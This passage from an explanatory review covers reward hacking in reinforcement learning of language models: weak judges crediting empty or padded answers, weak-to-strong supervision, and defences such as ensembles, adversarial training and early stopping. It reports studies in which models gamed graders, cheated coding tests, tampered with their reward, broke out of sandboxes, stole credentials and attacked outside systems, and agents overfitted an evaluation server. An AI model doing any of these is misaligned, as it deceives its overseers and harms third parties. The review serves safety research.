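| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the learner gained late in training was false credit. The learner's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Learners with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. The gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported with the same weak judge may also include some false credit.

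Judges gave false credit in three ways, about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

A stronger judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

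About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% went to checking facts or avoiding faults. This probably explains the result, because a learner can satisfy such a rubric by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights to test that explanation, and they trained each combination only once.

#### Empty answers that earn full marks

Some judges approve answers with no content. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that check answers to mathematics problems against the correct answers. One judge accepted a lone opening bracket as correct on 63% of problems.

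To predict which of these flaws a learner would exploit first, the researchers multiplied how often the learner produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. If the learner writes 256 answers per update, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards, while one that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The more common pattern should take over first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

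Learners exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, and the prediction was right in all 12. A prediction based only on the judge's weakest point was right in just six. High accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent exploitation. On hard problems, learners exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate model it was built from in one of three.

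All 12 cases involved hard problems, and GRPO's formula helps explain why. If only one of eight answers to a problem is rewarded, its advantage is 2.65. If six are rewarded, each has an advantage of 0.58. An empty answer that fools the judge therefore influences training much more when honest attempts usually fail.

The researchers had taught the learners these patterns before reinforcement learning. Without this step, only 19 in about 175,000 answers showed them, and the learners showed no exploitation within 300 updates. The study is therefore better evidence of which flaw a learner finds than of how often a learner finds one in ordinary training.

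#### Harder-to-see exploits

Other exploits look like good writing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length, and notes that they are harder to detect than rule-gaming with checkable rewards.

A capable model can also work out a judge's preferences deliberately. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote instructions for generating poems and saw only the scores from a judge with a hidden rubric. In one run, Claude Fable 5 tested different styles and isolated the features that raised the score. It closed 91% of the gap between having no guidance and seeing the rubric, using fewer than half of its 1,000 allowed scores. The agents had been told to do this, so it wasn't reward hacking, but a learner with the same skill could use it to exploit its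 teacher's rewards. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

### Hand-written rewards and wider misbehaviour

Learners also exploit hand-designed rewards, as with the boat-race agent and the reward flooding described earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which hand-designed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. None of the studies described here optimises equally hard against a learned and a hand-designed reward for the same task, so we can't compare how often each is exploited.

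The most worrying evidence about the effects of reward hacking comes from coding tasks, where a program typically gives the reward if the code passes its tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models.

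The researchers left three ways to cheat in the coding environment. In one version, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning and tested them on other tasks.

All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but only two learned to from the documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 65% of the time in an evaluation about framing a colleague, but only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time in three other evaluations. Training on the documents had already increased misbehaviour in two of the four models before they could cheat, so cheating may not be the only cause of the misbehaviour.

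A larger experiment produced more serious behaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

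The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward, so the problem would be easy to miss. The researchers found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage. They deliberately chose exploitable environments, so the experiment shows what can happen if reward hacking goes unchecked, not what a typical training run produces.

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking during training a plausible contributor. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its own assessment of the incidents that September.

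### Which failures are easier to see and repair?

Hand-written rewards usually fail more visibly than learned ones. A boat driving in circles is clearly not racing, and a person can find the rule that rewards it for circling. When a reward model or judge slightly overrates confident, thorough-sounding answers, each answer may look fine, and the decline appears only in comparison with the original model. There are exceptions, since an answer consisting of a lone bracket is an obvious failure of a learned reward, and a cheat that exploits a hand-written reward in one of thousands of coding tasks may go unnoticed.

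A hand-written reward is also easier to repair than a learned one, because a person can change the faulty line and test the new version. A judge model is the next easiest, since developers can edit its instructions. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a test environment for agents, reports that an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept them mistakenly. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

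Developers can't fix a loophole in a reward model by editing a line of code, so they have to retrain the model with new examples. Closing one loophole can also leave others open. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and the learner exploited another pattern in all four.

### Do the defences work?

#### Drift penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested drift penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score at a given amount of drift was the same for all of them. The penalty only made the learner stop sooner, so it worked much like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

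Some exploits require little drift from the starting policy. Suppose a cheat has a 1% probability under that policy and the learner comes to use it every time. The KL divergence is log(100), or about 4.6. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the penalty is about 0.09, far less than a reward of 1 for passing the tests. Consistent with this, Golechha and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.02, and their models learned to cheat at most of them. The strongest penalty may also have made cheating harder to monitor, because the models mentioned it less often in their written reasoning.

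Early stopping requires a signal that training has gone too far, and the teacher's own score can't provide one because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the learner itself:

1. Show the learner the rubric and have it write several answers to each question.
2. Measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric.
3. Stop training when this likelihood no longer catches up with the likelihood when the rubric is visible.

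The signal correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of their peak in every main run. But it measures how well the learner has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. The signal was still improving near the end of training with the strong judge, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

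#### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and lowers the reward when their scores disagree. If three models give an answer 5, 1 and 1, taking the lowest score means the learner gains nothing by exploiting an error in only one model. But if all three learned from the same data to overrate long answers, they might give a long answer 5, 5 and 5, and the ensemble would offer no protection.

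*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles as a defence in the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues reported the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

#### Relabelling the learner's current behaviour

Developers can collect new judgements on what the learner writes now, retrain the reward model, and continue. This directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar answers. If a learner covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an additional gain of

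β d log k

With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add 1.88 to the earlier gain of 1.36. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which is probably too optimistic. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the learner from the original policy in each round was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimisation. Each round also needs new labels from people or a judge model.

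#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for a reward model's mistakes before the learner does. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, which appeared at the ACL 2026 conference under the title *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, works as follows:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently.
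2. Have a well-behaved language model write new good answers, choosing from its likely next words the ones that lower the reward model's score.
3. Have a model trained on reversed preferences write new bad answers, choosing words that raise the score.
4. Keep the answers that make the reward model rank a pair wrongly, add them to the data with the correct ranking, and retrain.

On two safety datasets, this made the reward model more resistant on average to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, though slightly less resistant to changes in capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The researchers don't claim that the method finds every failure, and nobody checks each new answer by hand, so some of the added labels may be wrong.

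*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to find poor answers that get high scores. The model found such answers even for a 340-billion-parameter reward model. Retraining reward models on these answers made later RLHF more stable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that learners trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less and that a judge model preferred their answers, at two strengths of drift penalty. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further.

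#### Mixing in checkable rewards

Even a few checkable rewards can help, as Cheng and colleagues' answer checks did for step grades. But this works only where some tasks have checkable answers, and it doesn't protect qualities that the check ignores. Learners can also exploit the checker itself, as in the coding experiments.

#### How long were the tests?

A defence may look effective because training stopped before the learner found a way around it. Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with best-of-16 sampling and with reinforcement learning that they stopped early. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of about 1.8, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, a divergence of about 10. REFORM's tests are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under longer optimisation. The improved stability that Bukharin and colleagues report is better evidence for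 adversarial training.

Researchers have put drift penalties and early stopping through harder tests by continuing training until quality fell. Relabelling has been tested over several rounds of optimisation, but with a gold model in place of people. Cheng and colleagues trained long enough to see step grades fail when used without answer checks, though only on mathematics with small models.

None of these tests approaches the scale of training that companies use for their strongest models. Qi and colleagues write that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking, which they expect to become harder to remove as models improve. They recommend searching training environments for loopholes, monitoring what models do during training, and using methods that limit the wider damage from cheating that isn't prevented.

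## Who checks the teacher?

Most defences against exploitation need somebody to notice that the teacher's scores are wrong. Developers who relabel the learner's answers need better labels than the teacher's. Those who stop training early need a measure they trust more than the teacher, though that measure can also be wrong.

### The regress argument

A designer builds a teacher because the right reward is hard to write down. But the teacher has to learn from something, such as an outer objective, a set of human preferences or a list of written principles. If this source doesn't match what the designer wants, a well-trained teacher will reproduce the mismatch. A second teacher could supply the source, but it would need a source of its own. However many teachers are added, the original source is something a person chose, and people make mistakes in that choice just as they do when they write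 rewards. On this argument, a learned teacher moves the specification problem from writing the reward to choosing the source.

The teachers described so far fit this pattern. LIRPG takes the task reward as given, Eureka selects programs with a human-written fitness function, and people write the constitutions that guide AI feedback. The benchmark reward for walking turned out to be easy to exploit, and automated searches that relied on it produced humanoids that scored well while flailing.

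The argument proves that someone has to choose an outer objective, but not that choosing one is as hard as writing a training reward. An outer objective can be sparse because, unlike a training reward, it doesn't have to guide a beginner. For example, "the door is open" is much easier to write than a reward that teaches a robot to open the door. An outer objective can also be slow and laborious to evaluate, because a search uses it rarely. A person could watch a video of each of the 80 learners in a Eureka search, but could not score the 50 million steps that a single learner may train for.

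### Judging instead of producing

The best-known reply to the regress argument comes from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things that people couldn't do themselves.

The assumption that an answer is easier to judge than to produce fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where both take the same knowledge. Leike and colleagues point out that the assumption usually holds again if the answer must include an explanation, since an explanation is easier to check than to produce. Other outcomes are hard to judge because they are very technical, like machine code, or because their effects appear late, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem.

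For these cases they propose recursive reward modelling:

1. A person trains agent A₁ on a simple task, using a reward model fitted to the person's own judgements.
2. A₁ helps the person judge the work of A₂, which is learning a harder task. The person's assisted judgements train A₂'s reward model.
3. A₂ then helps the person judge A₃, and so on.

Suppose A₂ is learning to write fantasy novels. The person evaluating it cannot read a whole novel for every attempt, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The person combines the reports into a judgement.

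Leike and colleagues compare this with complexity theory. In some problems, such as finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once, a solution is easy to check but may be very hard to find. Ordinary reward modelling is similar, because the agent proposes x and the person checks whether a condition φ(x) holds. With one assistant, the condition can become "for every y, φ(x,y) holds", where x might be a plan and y a possible objection to it. The assistant looks for the most damaging objection, and the person only has to judge that one. The comparison shows how assistance could help people evaluate harder problems, but it assumes that they apply φ correctly, which they often don't.

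The person also has to divide the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the plot comes from an existing book, the novelist can copy a plot. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics had a similar gap, and the learner's answers became more complete but less accurate. Leike and colleagues suggest training another agent to point out what is missing from an evaluation.

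They leave open whether errors build up along the chain. As a simple illustration, let eₖ be the percentage of judgements that are wrong at stage k, and suppose

eₖ = a·eₖ₋₁ + 2

Each stage adds 2 percentage points of new error and multiplies the error it inherits by a. If assistants catch half of the errors they inherit, a is 0.5 and the total error never exceeds 4%. If each stage's mistakes mislead the next, so that a is 1.2, the error reaches about 52% after ten stages. The scheme therefore depends more on whether later stages correct or amplify mistakes than on having a perfect first judge. Leike and colleagues presented it as a research direction and did not promise that it would work.

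Their reply is convincing for tasks whose results can be checked part by part, such as a proof or a program with good tests. The regress argument is stronger when something important is hard to see from the result, as when a care robot scratches the itch but presses dangerously hard on the patient's arm. The argument also holds when people disagree about what they want, because better assistants would not settle whose preferences to use, a question Leike and colleagues set aside.

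### When the teacher is weaker than its learner

A judge with good assistants might still fall behind the learner. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small language models in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. To see how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels and called its performance the ceiling.

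Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 70% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that only matches the small model scores 0. The PGR is unstable when the small model's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 62%, an error of one percentage point in the large model's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

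Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even for very large gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
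| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra unsupervised fine-tuning |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, probably because a large model has already learned much of what a task requires and the labels only have to indicate which task it is. Larger students were also less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes, though they had more capacity to do so. The researchers built on this by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the labels. For the largest gap between supervisor and student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

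The results for predicting preferences were the worst, and they matter most for learned rewards because the student in that experiment was a reward model. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR, but the researchers could find that point only by checking against the correct labels. A person supervising a model that knows more than anyone else would not have those labels. Burns and colleagues also measured only accuracy and trained no learners on these rewards.

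Burns and colleagues list two reasons why the real problem may be harder. Their models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, so the ability was probably easy to draw out. And a future model may have learned enough about human behaviour to imitate a human supervisor's mistakes, whereas their student models were unlikely to have learned the mistakes small models make.

### What has changed since 2023?

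*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily on an image task as the gap between supervisor and student widened. This matches the chess results but not the language ones, so the effect of a larger gap depends on the task.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and attributes the main limits on generalization to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training for too long on weak labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses reward models and assumes that the strong model gained relevant knowledge in pretraining. That assumption is reasonable for familiar tasks but less certain for tasks that no human text describes.

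*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) moved from labels to reinforcement learning and tested noisy rewards, scarce data and rewards that models generate for themselves. Learners that generalised had a long period in which training reward and test performance rose together. Learners whose reward quickly reached its maximum had memorised the training problems. The best predictor of generalisation before training was whether the model's written steps supported its final answers. A small Llama model that had failed in all three settings succeeded after more pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

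*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the learner's reward from the difference between two versions of a small teacher model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Ordinary distillation pulls a learner towards its teacher, which hurts once the learner is better. The new method works because RLHF penalises drift from the starting model. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, so the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities recovers the reward, up to scale and a constant.

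Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a useful token from 0.2 to 0.4, and the strong learner already gives it 0.6. Ordinary distillation gives the token a reward of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the learner would use it less. Comparing the small model after training with the same model before training gives a reward of log(0.4/0.2) = +0.69, so the learner would use it more. With this reward, the small model doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as training changed it in the right direction. The paper reports improvements in learners that were already better than the trained small model.

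The largest improvement in PGR came from automating the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two people spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

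The agents had access to an evaluation server, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Real supervisors of a stronger model would lack this advantage, because computing a PGR requires correct answers. The same article reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic found that the agents exploited the evaluation in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated, and concluded that the bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. The regress argument predicts this bottleneck, since even an automated researcher needs a measure that somebody else has chosen.

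A reward model may also do well only on preferences like those it learned from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) is about this problem for strong reward models with weak supervisors.

### When the learner is its own teacher

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) almost entirely removed the outside standard. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself. After each answer, it chose a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and GRPO trained it on that number. When asking for the reward, Zhong told the model in 30 runs that it was in training and could shape itself, and in 30 others just asked for a grade. The rating reply was rewarded only for giving a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high ratings.

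All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a somewhat different model. Some models claimed humanlike feelings, some expressed bliss or love for the universe, and others wrote like a Party loyalist or produced hyphenated nonsense. One called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Another learned to praise its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved full marks.

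GRPO's arithmetic probably contributed. Each prompt had 16 answers. If 15 of them get an 8 and one gets a 9, the standard formula gives the 9 an advantage of 3.9, even if the extra point was luck. Training then reinforces whatever was unusual about that answer. The same network also rates the answers, so its rating standards shift as it trains, and nothing corrects the drift.

Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious may mean very little. Zhong filtered out the worst of these models in one analysis. All 60 runs used self-chosen rewards, so they don't show how much the personas would have varied with a fixed outside reward. Results from a 2-billion-parameter model given no criteria are also weak evidence about a system like DeepSeek-V4, which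 grades its own answers against rubrics.

Self-training can fail in mathematics too, where answers are right or wrong. In *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models write their own practice questions, and their performance can collapse after several rounds. A growing share of the questions were invalid, and many others reworded earlier ones. Keeping only questions on which the model's answers agreed made the problem of invalid questions worse. To address both problems, the researchers train the solver to reject invalid questions and use a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeats. The frozen copy can make mistakes, but its judgments don't shift as the learner changes.

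### Do judges favour their own work?

Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable models are no less biased towards their own outputs and can be more biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Such results need careful interpretation, because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is right. For this reason, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) runs sanity checks on the usual tests of self-preference.

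A model that doesn't favour its own work can still misjudge it by missing a mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that misunderstands its own experiment is unlikely to grade the write-up correctly.

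Self-preference may be small when quality is hard to define. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. In a case like this, using a judge from another company therefore removes little self-preference, but the choice of judge still affects what the learner becomes.

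The effect of self-preference on training depends on what the judge compares. If a judge adds one point to everything its own model writes, scores of 6, 7 and 8 become 7, 8 and 9. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the advantages stay the same. The bonus matters when the judge compares the learner's answers with a human reference, or when a developer uses the judge to choose between models. Within a group of answers, the greater danger is errors the judge shares with the learner, because a false belief that leads the model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer.

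### What can a person inspect?

Leike and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the reward separate from the policy. Anyone who understands the reward knows what the learner is training to do, and can tell whether a failure comes from the reward or from the learning. Some forms of reward are easier to understand than others.

| Form of the reward | What a person can read | What reading can miss |
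|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Every term and its weight | Which behaviour earns the most over a whole episode |
| Generated code | Every term, and the model's description of it | A description that doesn't match the formula |
| Rubric with a judge's reasons | The criteria, and an explanation of each verdict | Missing criteria, and explanations that didn't determine the verdict |
| Reward model's weights | Numbers with no individual meaning | Almost everything, so people have to test the model's scores |

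A person can read a reward and still miss its faults. Participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment had to check only four numbers they had chosen themselves, yet more than half submitted a faulty reward. The mistake was in how the numbers added up over 200 steps. Calculating the best policy under a reward, or training a quick learner on it, can reveal more than reading it again.

People can run the same checks on generated code. In Eureka's object-rotation program, putting two or three speeds into the formula is enough to show that the speed penalty doesn't match the model's description.

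A person can check the balance of a rubric's criteria before training starts. Adding up the weights in the medical rubrics would have shown how little went to checking facts. The results of *R-Align* suggest that the judge's explanations are useful too, but a judge can give a fluent explanation for a verdict that depended on something else, such as length.

A reward model has nothing comparable to read. Zheng and colleagues trained new learners on their reward network to find out what it encouraged, and Lyu and colleagues found that a judge accepted a lone bracket when they gave it one. The 2023 survey *AI Alignment* treats transparency tools, which help people see what happens inside a network, as a separate requirement of recursive reward modelling, for both the reward model and the agent. These examples all concern faults that somebody found, so they don't show how many a typical inspection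 misses.

Some developers may have another model check the teacher. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that keep learning after deployment, and reports that verification of changes is gradually shifting from people to world models, which predict what a robot's actions will do. It proposes keeping this check within limits that people oversee. A world model that is poor at predicting falls would approve unsafe changes, so somebody has to test it too.

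People have time to check only a few outputs, so it matters which ones they look at. Suppose 1% of a learner's answers exploit a flaw in the teacher. A random sample of 100 answers would contain no exploits 37% of the time. But exploits earn high scores by definition. If they all fall in the top-scoring 5% of answers, they make up a fifth of that group, and a random sample of 20 from it would contain none only about 1% of the time. The person checking still has to recognise an exploit, which is easy when the answer is a lone bracket and hard when it is a confident medical answer with one wrong fact.
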